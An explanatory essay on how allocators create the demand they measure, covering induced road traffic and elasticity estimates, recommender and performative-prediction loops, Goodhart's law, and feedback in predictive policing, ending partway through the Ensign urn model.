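# How automated resource allocators create the demand they respond to

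## How an allocator can create the demand it measures

Governments and companies often decide where to put a limited resource by measuring where people already use it or seem to need it. A highway agency counts vehicles, a police department counts recorded crimes, and a video site counts clicks. A person, office or program that does this round after round is an allocator, and the count it relies on is its demand signal. The supply an allocator sends out in one round often changes the next round's count, so supply does not always just follow demand.

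The allocator measures demand, predicts where it will arise next, sends the resource there, and measures demand again after the resource has had an effect. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle for systems that use machine learning, meaning programs fitted to past data. Such a system records some features of a person, predicts an outcome and makes a decision. The observed result is then added to the data used to refit the program, a step called retraining.

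Road building is the oldest well-studied case. Planners count traffic, widen the roads that are filling up, and count again after drivers have adjusted to the change.

In predictive policing, a program uses past crime records to pick the districts that officers will patrol. Those officers then write some of the records that the program uses to pick the next districts.

A recommender system picks which videos or articles a site shows each user, and it ranks them largely by past clicks. Users can click only on what the site shows them, and what they watch may change what they like over time.

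An allocator doesn't need a computer to create the demand it measures. British road planning from the 1940s onwards followed an approach later nicknamed "predict and provide". Goodwin, in *Beyond ‘Predict and Provide’*, lists its steps: forecast the growth of traffic, calculate the road space it will need, provide that space, and expect congestion to end. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the British Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) reports that officials had recognised since the 1930s that new roads bring new traffic. Yet in the late 1970s the ministry decided that extra capacity made no material difference to the volume of traffic, apart from a few special cases such as estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for that decision, but appraisals of major roads through the 1980s normally followed it. *Transport modelling in the context of the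 'predict and provide' paradigm*, which draws on the opinions of modellers, planners and politicians, suggests why people accepted forecasts that left out this kind of traffic. They used forecasts mainly to decide where and when to build a road, hardly ever whether to build it, and the missing traffic was much the same in every version of the plan.

An autonomous allocator measures, decides and updates itself without a person deciding each round. Even a spreadsheet that reorders stock every night would qualify, since the term implies nothing about intelligence or intent. Pagan and colleagues describe a fully automated system as one where the decision depends only on the prediction, usually through a threshold, such as lending if the predicted chance of repayment exceeds some value. A human decision-maker can also use information from outside the data, such as a report that the new road is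 full of people who used to take the train. In the British case, though, people had such information for decades and left it out of the calculation. Automation also shortens each round, since a site can retrain its recommender overnight, while a motorway takes years to build.

### Created demand and its three channels

Created demand is the part of the demand signal that would not exist if the allocator had made different allocations earlier. If S(a) is the signal that follows the actual allocations, a, and S(b) is the signal that would have followed some alternative, b, over the same period, then created demand is S(a) − S(b).

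The amount of demand an allocation creates depends on the alternative it is compared with, such as no new road, a smaller road or a railway. Demand under that alternative, S(b), cannot be observed because the alternative never happens. An estimate of it is called a counterfactual baseline. The difference is negative when an allocation removes demand that would otherwise have appeared. SACTRA, the committee that advised the British government on trunk roads, made this comparison in 1994 when it asked whether improving roads brings in traffic that would not otherwise be there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a similar measure of a digital platform's power, which is how much people's data would differ, on average, if the firm had acted otherwise.

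An allocation can change the signal through people's behaviour, through the record, or through people's preferences.

The behaviour channel is the most familiar. A wider road makes a journey quicker, so some people who would have stayed at home or taken the bus drive instead. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, a bank rates an applicant as risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People can also respond by leaving. Voice assistants that misunderstand non-native speakers lose them as users, so the data for the next version come even more heavily from native speakers.

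In the record channel, people behave as they did before, but the allocation changes which events enter the data. Police register crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol, so two districts with the same number of burglaries can produce very different signals if one has more officers. A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. Recommenders have this channel too, because the time a user spends on a type of video depends on how often the site offered it, even if the user's tastes don't change.

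In the preference channel, an allocator changes what people want. Pagan and colleagues simulated a site with 1,000 users, each with a level of interest in an item, from 0 to 1. The site recommended the item to users whose predicted interest exceeded 0.5, and each round moved users' interest towards what the site had shown them. Interest rose among users who started above 0.5 and fell among those who started below it, until the two groups were far apart. Pagan and colleagues assumed that recommendations shift interests, so their simulation illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how strongly real users respond.

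A rough way to tell changed behaviour from changed preferences is to imagine withdrawing the allocation. If the extra lane closes and drivers go back to the bus, their preferences were probably the same and only the travel time had changed. If viewers go looking for a genre after the site has stopped showing it, the viewers themselves have changed. Habits make the distinction less clear, and several channels can operate in one system.

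A loop can also make the signal more accurate. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the site initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on the same scale. Its recommendations produced clicks, which corrected the estimate until the error disappeared.

Latent demand complicates the definition. It is demand that already existed but did not show in the signal because supply or exposure was lacking. *Rebound Effects*, from the Victoria Transport Policy Institute (VTPI) in Canada, uses the term for travel that congestion holds back and that appears once the roads clear. When a new road releases such trips, they enter the traffic count only because of the road. They are strictly created demand, because the definition concerns the signal, even though the road did not create the wish to travel. Whether the signal would have existed without the allocation is a separate question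 from whether people already had the want, and neither can be answered from a traffic count.

The distinction affects how to judge the result. Released latent demand may be exactly what the allocator was meant to serve. An unrecorded burglary that a patrol discovers is real, and the problem is that equally real burglaries elsewhere go uncounted. A taste that a recommender has produced did not exist beforehand, at least not in that form.

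### How far the loop runs

How much demand an allocator creates depends on how strongly use responds to supply. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in supply. For roads, *Background on Induced Travel*, from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation in California, defines it as the percentage rise in vehicle miles travelled in an area when lane miles there rise by 1%. An elasticity of 0 means that people drive as much as before, while an elasticity of 1 means that driving grows in proportion to lane miles.

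An invented example shows the effect of elasticity over repeated rounds. Let K be the capacity of a road, starting at 1, and let use be 1.2 × K^e, where e is the elasticity. The road is congested when use exceeds capacity. Each round, the planner sets the next round's capacity equal to current use. In the first round, use is 1.2 whatever the value of e, so the planner sees a 20% shortfall and expands capacity to 1.2.

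| Elasticity e | Capacity after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 2.26 | about 2.49 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 6.19 | never |

Capacity K stops changing when K = 1.2 × K^e, which gives K = 1.2^(1/(1 − e)). The exponent 1/(1 − e) is 1 when e is 0, 2 when e is 0.5 and 5 when e is 0.8, and it has no finite value when e is 1. Capacity then grows by 20% a round without limit, and the road is as congested in the tenth round as in the first.

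If capacity had stayed at 1, use would have stayed at 1.2 in every row. So with e = 0.5, 0.24 of the final 1.44 is created demand. With e = 0.8, created demand is 1.29 of the final 2.49, more than half. A planner who watched only the count might be pleased with either outcome, since the shortage is gone. All four rows also look alike after one round.

Engineers would call the loop in the lower three rows positive feedback, because it amplifies the initial push. Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that positive feedback must grow without limit, since saturation, for example, can stop the growth. Here the loop settles whenever e is below 1. Real elasticities vary with place and time, and money or land would run out long before capacity grew without limit. But the high values are plausible, as NCST summarises road studies as finding that traffic grows almost in proportion to new capacity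 within a few years. The British appraisals of the 1980s in effect assumed the case in the top row.

### Outside drift, forecast error and Goodhart's law

In the bottom row, use goes 1.2, 1.44, 1.73. The count would be identical in every round if e were really 0 and rising incomes pushed up traffic by 20% a round, whatever anyone built. So no analysis of the series alone can show whether the planner is creating the growth or merely keeping up with it.

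The same problem arises in machine learning with concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift performative when a deployed model's predictions cause it and intrinsic when something else does. Both can happen at once, and ordinary drift detectors don't distinguish them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples: an ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of any model, whereas a system that predicts who needs urgent care may alter who turns up. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal process has changed, and finds in simulated data that different origins leave different patterns. These patterns may help to tell causes apart, but that takes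 more than a single count like the one in the road example.

Forecast error is the difference between what happened and what forecasters expected, while created demand is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose forecasters expect 120 vehicles a minute on a widened road and 120 arrive, but only 105 would have come without the widening. The forecast error is zero and created demand is 15. Goodwin reports that the body running England's main roads confused the two for about two decades, estimating induced traffic from the gap between forecast and outcome. National forecasts in those years were too high, so the method tended to understate induced traffic.

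Goodhart's law is harder to separate from allocation loops. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as a case where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. One of the paper's four variants, causal Goodhart, closely resembles an allocation loop. For example, a developer uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds many in one place, which changes the wind enough to invalidate the model.

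An allocation can change a signal without making it a worse measure of the goal. If a highway agency aims to serve trips, the new traffic created by widening a road consists of real trips, and the count measures them as accurately as before. This may not hold if the aim is to relieve congestion. A signal can also mislead an agency whose actions haven't changed it. An agency that picks the ten sites with the highest readings on a noisy instrument will pick partly for noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Extra police patrols can both raise the crime count in a district and make it a poorer guide to where crime is.

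*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, based on whether people are gaming the measure. Goodhart's law in its popular form is about people gaming a measure once it has become a target, as when borrowers rearrange their finances to score better on a credit model. Drivers who follow a navigation service change the traffic without gaming anything.

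### Predictions that defeat themselves

A loop can also make the prediction that started it wrong, as in the case of the navigation service. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. The service predicts that a small country road will be fastest, many drivers take it, and it becomes too congested to be the fastest.

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or programs base decisions on it. It is self-fulfilling if it makes itself come true and self-defeating if it makes itself fail. As an example of a self-fulfilling prediction, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a site that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and so makes a click more likely. Gower-Winter and colleagues define the two types by their effect on later data. In a self-fulfilling loop, cases like the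 one that received the prediction become more common, and in a self-defeating loop they become rarer, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an early debate among economists about this effect. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern thought it ruled out reliable economic forecasting. Three economists answered him in 1954 by showing that a published forecast can account for its own influence and still come true, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

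Some allocations are meant to make the predictions behind them fail. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) mentions a job centre in Bavaria that assigns training to unemployed people whom a model rates as likely to stay out of work. If the training succeeds, they find work and the prediction turns out to be wrong. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that give follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. When the care works, those patients do not come back. The created demand is then negative, because the allocation has removed part of the signal that justified it. A model retrained on the new records, without any note of who received the care, could rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital might withdraw the care that kept them well.

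What the allocator counts can also affect whether a loop defeats or fulfils a prediction. After the concert, the prediction about travel time on the country road fails, but an agency that counted vehicles there would see a sharp rise in demand and might well widen the road.

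## Induced demand: new roads and the traffic they bring

When a highway agency widens a busy road, traffic on it usually grows, but not all of that growth is new driving. Some of it is diverted traffic, which consists of drivers who have moved over from other roads, so traffic on those roads falls. Induced traffic is driving that would not have happened anywhere without the extra capacity. Researchers have to look at a whole city or network to find it, so *Induced Travel Primer* (Handy and Volker, 2025) defines induced travel as a net increase in vehicle miles across the road network.

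Induced traffic can also be latent demand, meaning trips that people already wanted to make. In *Downs's Law Revisited*, the economist Anas (2025) gives the extreme case of a suburb whose residents want to reach a business district but have no road to it. When the road opens, all the traffic on it is both induced and latent demand. If the road then attracts new families to the suburb, their trips are new demand.

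Traffic counts on a single route rarely show how much traffic is induced. Goodwin quotes a 1938 study for the Ministry of Transport on the Great West Road in London, which opened in 1925 and immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route. Traffic on the old route did not fall, so the new road's traffic could not have come only from drivers switching routes. Both roads then grew steadily busier, but more people were buying cars in those years, and the counts can't show how much of the later growth would have happened without the new road.

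Writers use the terms differently. Goodwin uses "induced traffic" only for vehicles and "induced demand" more broadly, to include changes in passengers, timing and destinations. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, told the news site Streetsblog that induced travel is the broader term and induced demand is one component of it.

### From a new route to a new home

Suppose an agency widens the main road into a city. Drivers who had been using back streets switch to it within days, or within minutes if a satnav sends them there. This switch, called diversion, adds to total traffic only if their new route is longer.

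Other drivers change when they travel. Someone who used to leave home at six to avoid the queue can now leave at half past seven. The number of vehicles over the day stays the same, so analysts don't usually count this as induced traffic, but the rush hour fills up again.

Some bus and train passengers start to drive. People who already drive go further, to a cheaper supermarket or a better job, and make trips they would once have skipped or combined with another errand. A household may buy a second car, which makes driving the easy choice for many other trips. Over several years, families and firms move to places the road has made convenient, and each move changes their whole pattern of travel. Haulage companies relocate warehouses, and plumbers and delivery drivers fit an extra call into the day.

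Many of these responses are slow. The British advisory committee SACTRA concluded that induced traffic may double between the first and the fifth year after a road opens. The standard British forecasting model can't reproduce that build-up. It estimates how many trips people make, where they go, and which mode and route they use, then calculates a final balance between traffic and travel times, but not how long it takes to reach that balance. Goodwin adds that the more responses a model leaves out, the more likely it is to underestimate induced traffic.

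### Downs's law

In 1962 the American economist Anthony Downs proposed a law of peak-hour congestion on expressways. As Amedi (2026) states it in *Who Drives the Fundamental Law of Road Congestion?*, extra capacity leads to a proportional increase in driving, so peak-hour speed returns to its original level. A proportional increase means an elasticity of 1. People who had been avoiding the expressway at rush hour return to it until it is no faster than their alternatives.

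Downs was writing only about expressways at peak hour. As Anas reads him, Downs also observed that adding capacity to an expressway eases congestion, both there and on competing streets. Later economists tested a broader version of the law, which covers all driving on a city's highways over a year. Amedi says the reason is practical, since nobody has comprehensive long-term records of travel speeds, whereas records of traffic volumes go back decades.

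### Why comparing cities misleads

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) first compares traffic on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to see whether people drive more in cities with more roads. Before any adjustment, areas with 1% more road had about 1.24% more traffic. Much of this arises because large cities have both more roads and more people, and the figure drops to 0.86% after adjusting for population and geography.

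A harder problem is that traffic can also affect road building. If governments build where they expect traffic to grow, the comparison attributes driving to the new roads that would have happened anyway, and the estimate is too high. If they build to prop up declining cities, the estimate is too low. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is happening.

Duranton and Turner got round this with instrumental variables. An instrument, in this sense, is something that helps to determine how many roads a city has but has no other connection with how much people drive there today. They took three from old maps:

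- the 1947 plan for the interstate network, much of which the government later built;
- the railway lines of 1898, many of which later became roads;
- the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, which many highways still follow.

None of the people behind these maps was trying to serve the car traffic of the 1980s. The 1947 planners were told to link the main cities, serve national defence and connect with Canada and Mexico. The length of highway they planned for each city was in line with its population at the time but unrelated to how fast it was growing. Railway companies wanted a quick profit from trains, and explorers wanted an easy way through. The method still needs an adjustment for population, because large cities received more planned highway in 1947 and also have more traffic now.

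The calculation first predicts each city's interstate lanes from the old maps, then relates driving to the predicted lanes instead of the actual ones. The prediction leaves out any lanes that a city gained because of a recent surge in traffic. The resulting elasticity is 1.03, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.25. The estimate is 1.10 using only the 1947 plan, 1.03 using only the railways and 0.75 using only the expeditions. When Duranton and Turner instead followed the same cities over time, they got 1.00.

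The best reason to believe the result is that methods with different weaknesses agree. Old railways could have shaped cities in ways that still affect driving, for instance by attracting industries that now use lorries. That would make the railway instrument invalid, but it wouldn't explain why changes within cities over ten years give almost the same answer. The instrumental estimates are also somewhat higher than those from simple comparisons, which suggests that new lanes went to places with weak demand for travel.

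Even with an elasticity near 1, road building accounts for only a minority of the growth in American interstate traffic. In the average metropolitan area, interstate driving rose from 7.8 million vehicle kilometres a day in 1983 to 16.0 million in 2003, while interstate lanes grew by only 12%. With an elasticity of 1.03, driving in 2003 would have been roughly 14.2 million kilometres a day without the extra lanes. The lanes therefore created about 1.8 million kilometres of daily driving, a ninth of the 2003 total. The remaining 6.4 million kilometres of growth had other causes, such as a larger population.

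### Where the new traffic came from

Duranton and Turner also tried to trace the extra traffic that would follow a 10% increase in a city's interstate lanes.

| Source of the extra interstate traffic | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Lorries and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by people who already live there | 9–39% |
| People who move to the city | 5–21% |
| Diversion from other major roads | 0–10% |

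The high ends of these ranges add up to almost the whole increase, and the low ends to a third of it, so part of the traffic may come from a source not in the table. The range for existing residents is especially wide because the surveys recorded how far each household drove but not on which roads. A 10% increase in interstates raised household driving by about 1.1%. That extra driving explains 9% of the new interstate traffic if people spread it over all roads, and 39% if they did all of it on interstates.

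Duranton and Turner were surprised to find that little of the new traffic was diverted from other roads, so most of it was induced. They also found no sign that cities with more buses had less driving. Downs's law would predict this, since each driver who switches to the bus leaves space on the road for another.

### Europe, tolls and second cars

Later studies have found a wider range of elasticities. In *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021) considered the earlier evidence inconclusive (they cite Hymel 2019 for an overview). They studied 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005, using the length of nearby Roman roads as their main instrument. Their preferred elasticity is 1.2, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 1.8, which is consistent with Downs's law but also with a much weaker response.

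Tolls made a large difference. In 2005, 285 of the cities had no toll highways and 77 charged tolls on all of them. Garcia-López and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.9 where there are no tolls and 0.3 where tolls cover the whole network, falling below 1 at about 56% coverage. One likely reason is that drivers still pay the toll when the queue disappears, so the time saved matters less to the overall decision and persuades fewer people to make the trip.

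The direction of this result is more certain than the exact figures. The Roman roads predict modern highways less well in this part of the analysis, and the researchers had toll data for 2005 only. They assume that governments introduced tolls to pay for highways and not in response to traffic, and they warn that this may not hold everywhere. Few of the tolls were congestion charges, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a rush-hour charge would do. The researchers also found that congestion falls as public transport expands, contrary to the American result for buses.

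Amedi's study for the Bank of Israel used records on 3.2 million adults, about two-thirds of the country's adults, and took the distance each car had travelled from mandatory vehicle inspections. It compared 2015 with 2019 in 2,568 neighbourhoods and measured road capacity as the lane kilometres within 10 kilometres of each one. The elasticity of distance driven with respect to capacity was about 0.75 in urban neighbourhoods and above 1 in the centres of the largest cities. Outside urban neighbourhoods it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

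These differences make sense if people respond to the time they save. A wider road saves little time where there was no queue, so drivers there have little reason to change what they do.

The records also show that about three-quarters of the urban effect came from residents owning more cars. Households that kept the same number of cars hardly drove further than before. The typical buyer was a young family on a low to middle income buying a second car. Amedi had no instrument like the old maps and adjusted instead for changes in population, income, public transport and other conditions. The urban elasticity would still be 0.66 on deliberately cautious assumptions about what those adjustments missed.

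Smaller roads seem to bring less traffic. In *Measuring Induced Travel Elasticities associated with Local Roads from Trip Generation*, Noland (2025) used road data from New Jersey and Maryland to calculate the induced travel elasticity that the streets of one new housing development would have. It was generally lower than for larger roads, but it depended heavily on the assumed number of trips per household.

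Caltrans (2025), California's transport department, reports that its environmental reviews now account for induced travel, assuming an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. It acknowledges that individual regions will differ. A brief from the Center for Emissions Reduction, Resiliency, and Climate Adaptation in Transportation (2025) calls the evidence for induced travel robust and cites several recent reviews. The Israeli results suggest that regional differences could be large, since they include elasticities near 0 and above 1 within one country.

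### How "predict and provide" closes the loop

Induced traffic becomes part of a loop when planners respond to traffic by building roads, as "predict and provide" required. Each new road brought extra trips, which raised the next traffic count and the trend forecasters drew from it. They projected the higher trend as if rising incomes or a growing population had caused all of it, and the new forecast showed a need for another road.

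British appraisals in the 1980s left out induced traffic, which made each new road look better in two ways. Goodwin explains that forecasters overestimated how bad conditions would become without the road, because they assumed traffic would keep growing even where jams would have deterred some drivers. They also overestimated how good conditions would be with the road, because they ignored the traffic it would bring. In a 1980 case the House of Lords had ruled that objectors could not challenge traffic forecasts at a road inquiry, in effect because the forecasts were government policy. In 1989 the government published much higher forecasts than ever before, along with a much larger road programme called *Roads for Prosperity*.

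A second loop can run through public transport. A new road draws passengers away from buses and trains, the operators cut services or raise fares to cover the loss, and more passengers switch to driving. Martin Mogridge and colleagues described this in the 1980s as the Downs–Thomson paradox. In the worst case, everyone, including drivers, has a slower journey than before the road opened.

Traffic can respond strongly to new roads without creating a feedback loop. Duranton and Turner found that new interstate lanes brought more traffic to American cities, but the amount of traffic a city already had seems to have had little or no influence on whether it received new lanes. Engineers may still have widened the busiest roads within each city, which citywide figures would not show.

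### Is road building futile?

Some critics conclude that building roads to deal with traffic is pointless. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments widen roads to relieve congestion.
2. Traffic grows in proportion to capacity, so each lane ends up as full as before.
3. Delay depends on how full the lanes are.
4. Widening therefore leaves delay unchanged in the long run.
5. A wider road that leaves delay unchanged is worth nothing.

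There is good evidence that traffic grew in proportion to road capacity on American interstates between 1983 and 2003, and some evidence that it did so in the centres of Israel's largest cities. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. With an elasticity of 0.75, a 10% increase in capacity brings 7.4% more traffic and leaves 2.4% fewer vehicles in each lane. This provides some relief, but much less than a planner would expect if they assumed that traffic would stay the same.

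Anas rejects both Duranton and Turner's measurement and their conclusion. He objects that their regression uses vehicle kilometres, which measure road use, and leaves out travel times, so it doesn't measure congestion, which is lost time. He also argues that traffic can't normally grow in full proportion to capacity, because people make the new trips only because travel has become quicker and would stop making them if all the time savings disappeared.

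A little algebra shows the force of this. Suppose travel time depends on the ratio of traffic to capacity, and let ε be the percentage by which it rises when that ratio goes up by 1%. Let η be the percentage by which trips fall when travel time rises by 1%. Now add 1% to capacity and call the resulting percentage increase in trips ρ. The ratio of traffic to capacity falls by 1 − ρ per cent, so travel time falls by ε(1 − ρ) per cent and trips rise by ηε(1 − ρ) per cent. This last figure must equal ρ, which gives

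ρ = ηε / (1 + ηε)

ρ stays below 1 for any finite η. In Anas's examples, a 1% increase in capacity with η at 0.5 raises trips by 0.66% and cuts travel time by 1.35%. With η at 0.1, trips rise by 0.29% and travel time falls by 2.86%. These figures imply that ε is about 4, which fits a road so congested that nearly all the travel time is delay. Both changes would be smaller on a less congested road. As evidence that η is modest, Anas cites a 1978 study that put it at 0.8 in Boston and 0.4 in Louisville.

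The formula holds the population constant, but a better road may also attract newcomers, who add more trips. In Anas's model of this effect, land prices rise and wages fall as people arrive, which slows further arrivals. The journey remains quicker than it was before the road in every version of the model. In his simulation of Chicago, a 20% increase in road capacity over 30 years, mostly in the outer suburbs, raised driving by only 2%. That implies an elasticity of about 0.1, which is far below any measured on American interstates and depends on how the model represents people's choices.

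Amedi offers a way to reconcile this theory with the measurements. In the models in Anas's 2024 paper, everyone owns a car, or equivalently, owning one is free. In Amedi's simplest model, identical residents must pay a fixed cost to own a car. When only some of them own cars, owners and non-owners must be equally well off, because otherwise more people would buy or sell. A wider road makes driving quicker, so more people buy cars until travel is as slow as before, and ρ is exactly 1. In the formula, this means η is infinite. Once everyone owns a car, there are no more buyers, and ρ falls below 1, as Anas says it should.

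If this is right, Downs's law holds only where many households could still buy a car. The United States had 658 vehicles per thousand people in 1983 and 913 in 2023. Amedi expects that a new study of American cities would find an elasticity below 1, but nobody has confirmed this yet.

Direct evidence on speed would be the most useful, but only a little exists. Amedi cites work by Akbar and colleagues, who compared cities in India and around the world and found that travel in congested conditions was no faster in those with more major roads. Kim found that roadworks in California raised speeds only briefly before extra traffic cancelled the gain. Both findings count against Anas's argument, although the comparison between cities has the weakness that led Duranton and Turner to look for instruments.

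These findings don't contradict another of his points, that a widened road can relieve congestion and still be as slow as ever ten years later because the city has grown in the meantime. Residents who remember the old queues will think the project failed, even if the queues would have been longer without it.

Full rebound is therefore possible but not inevitable. It is most likely in dense cities with congested roads, where many households have one car or none. The pressure to build is often strongest in these same cities.

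### What the extra travellers gain, and what they cost others

If a wider road leaves delay unchanged, its value depends on what the new travellers gain. The futility argument also claims that such a road is worthless, but Goodwin insists that induced traffic exists because the people in it benefit. Their gains range from nearly all of the time saved, for someone who was almost willing to travel at the old journey time, to nearly nothing, for someone who only just finds the trip worthwhile at the new one. Appraisers therefore credit new travellers with half the saving on average, a convention called the rule of a half.

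New travellers also slow everyone else down. Suppose 1,000 people make a journey that takes 30 minutes, and a wider road would cut it to 20 if nobody else joined them. Instead, 200 more people join, and the journey takes 24 minutes. The original 1,000 save 6 minutes each rather than 10, so the extra traffic reduces their total saving by 4,000 minutes, to 6,000. The new travellers gain half of the 6-minute saving on average, or 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 minutes in total. The road's total benefit is therefore 6,600 minutes, while ignoring induced traffic would give an estimate of 10,000.

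The extra traffic reduces the road's net benefit by an even larger proportion. If the road costs the equivalent of 6,000 minutes, its net benefit drops from 4,000 minutes to 600, a fall of 85%. SACTRA found in 1994 that the loss to other drivers is usually much greater than the gain to the new ones, as in this example. These figures don't include noise and pollution from the extra traffic.

If the journey went straight back to 30 minutes, the original travellers would gain nothing, and neither would the new ones under the rule of a half. SACTRA treated this as the extreme case in which a road fills up and brings no benefit. Goodwin, a member of the committee, now thinks it was a mistake to frame the question that way and has apologised for it. The case requires people who care so little about their trips that the road would be empty if travel took slightly longer and overflowing if it took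 slightly less. Real travellers differ in how much they value a trip, so some gain. Even if the road did fill up completely, people would benefit in the years before.

The identical residents in Amedi's simplest model are people of this kind, since those who buy a car are no better off than those who don't. When Amedi lets residents differ in income or in how much they want to travel, some car owners are clearly better off with a car, as Goodwin would expect. So a high elasticity weakens the case for a road without showing that the road is useless. Goodwin thinks the decline of public transport is a more convincing reason why a road might bring zero or even negative benefit, because it makes travel worse for people who never use the road.

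Goodwin also criticises the opposite assumption, that new roads bring no extra traffic. British guidance still generally treats the total amount of freight traffic as fixed, which he calls simply wrong. The American results support him, since lorries and other commercial vehicles responded at least as strongly as other traffic and made up a fifth or more of the increase.

Extra use is not always a problem for the supplier. Bus and rail operators expect more passengers when they improve a service, and mostly welcome them, because an extra passenger seldom delays the others unless the vehicle is already crowded.

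Removing road space can also reduce traffic. Sally Cairns, Goodwin and colleagues collected about 100 cases where roads had lost space, mostly because authorities had given it to buses, cyclists or pedestrians. Some of the traffic disappeared, and the disruption was often less than people had feared.

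## Recorded demand: what a patrol allocator learns when it sees only where it looks

A traffic counter records every vehicle that passes it, but many crimes never enter police records. Extra patrols can therefore raise the number of recorded crimes through the record channel, without increasing the amount of crime.

Police records include discovered incidents, which happen while officers are present, such as a drug deal on a street corner, and reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, such as a burglary. Suppose 1,000 drug offences take place in a district each year and each patrol car discovers 10 of them. One car produces 10 records and five cars produce about 50. The extra 40 records are created demand, although there are still 1,000 offences.

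National statistics show how far police records can diverge from actual crime. Police in England and Wales recorded about 5.2 million crimes in the year to March 2026, excluding fraud and computer misuse, compared with 3.6 million in the year to March 2015. *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), attributes most of the growth over the last ten years to better recording. The ONS survey that asks people which crimes they have suffered shows long-term falls in theft, criminal damage and violence since the mid-1990s. Victims told the police about only 36% of the incidents in the latest survey, with the same exclusions. The ONS calls the police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". The Home Office's *Seizures of drugs in England and Wales financial year ending 2025* (2026) similarly warns that the number of seizures depends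 partly on police activity and does not indicate how common drugs are.

There is also evidence that police numbers affect the record directly. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police records with victim survey data in 21 areas of England and Wales between 2001 and 2008. More police meant less crime, but a larger share of crime, especially violent crime, entered the statistics. Police records alone would therefore understate how much violence the extra officers prevented. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), traced the problem to how the police recorded violent incidents, not to the public's reporting habits. The study concerns the size of police forces, so it supports the claim that policing affects what gets recorded, but it doesn't show that a program's patrols feed back into its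 forecasts.

### PredPol's formula

PredPol is a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, and the Los Angeles police were among its early users. Its model comes from seismology, where one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into boxes 150 metres square and give the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as

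λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers every crime recorded in that box before time t, and tᵢ is the time of crime i.

The first term, μₙ, is the background rate, which is high if the box has had many recorded crimes over the past year. Each crime adds a temporary extra risk, which starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. This extra risk totals θ over time, the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary today would raise the expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day, and about half of that increase would remain after a week.

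In the Los Angeles trial, the program refitted the model early each morning on the previous 365 days of records. It then produced a patrol map for officers, marking the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

The formula has no term for where officers have been. The sum includes only recorded crimes, so λ forecasts the rate of recorded crime. An incident that officers discover while patrolling a box can raise the box's rate immediately through the temporary term, and for up to a year through the background rate. Mohler and colleagues also note that the model does not account for police intervention, which may interrupt a run of crimes.

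Patrol officers can discover crime only where they go, and under this system they go where the forecast sends them. Seismologists don't have this difficulty, because seismographs are everywhere and pick up an earthquake wherever it happens, an observation by Haskins that *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats.

### Two areas with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a model simple enough for a proof. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with a probability equal to that area's share of the records so far. If 60 of the first 100 records come from A, the officer goes to A with a probability of 60%. Any crime the officer finds becomes a new record. At first, the model leaves out crimes reported by residents.

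Mathematicians describe this with an urn. It holds one red ball for each of A's records and one black ball for each of B's. The officer draws a ball, visits the matching area, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime.

Suppose a visit to either area finds a crime with the same probability, λ. Let A have a records and B have b, so that A's share is x = a/(a + b). On any day, the officer adds a record for A with probability xλ and one for B with probability (1 − x)λ. The chance that the next record belongs to A is therefore

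xλ / (xλ + (1 − x)λ) = x

The crime rate cancels out, so new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, whatever those are. After the next record, A's expected share is (a + x)/(a + b + 1), which again equals x.

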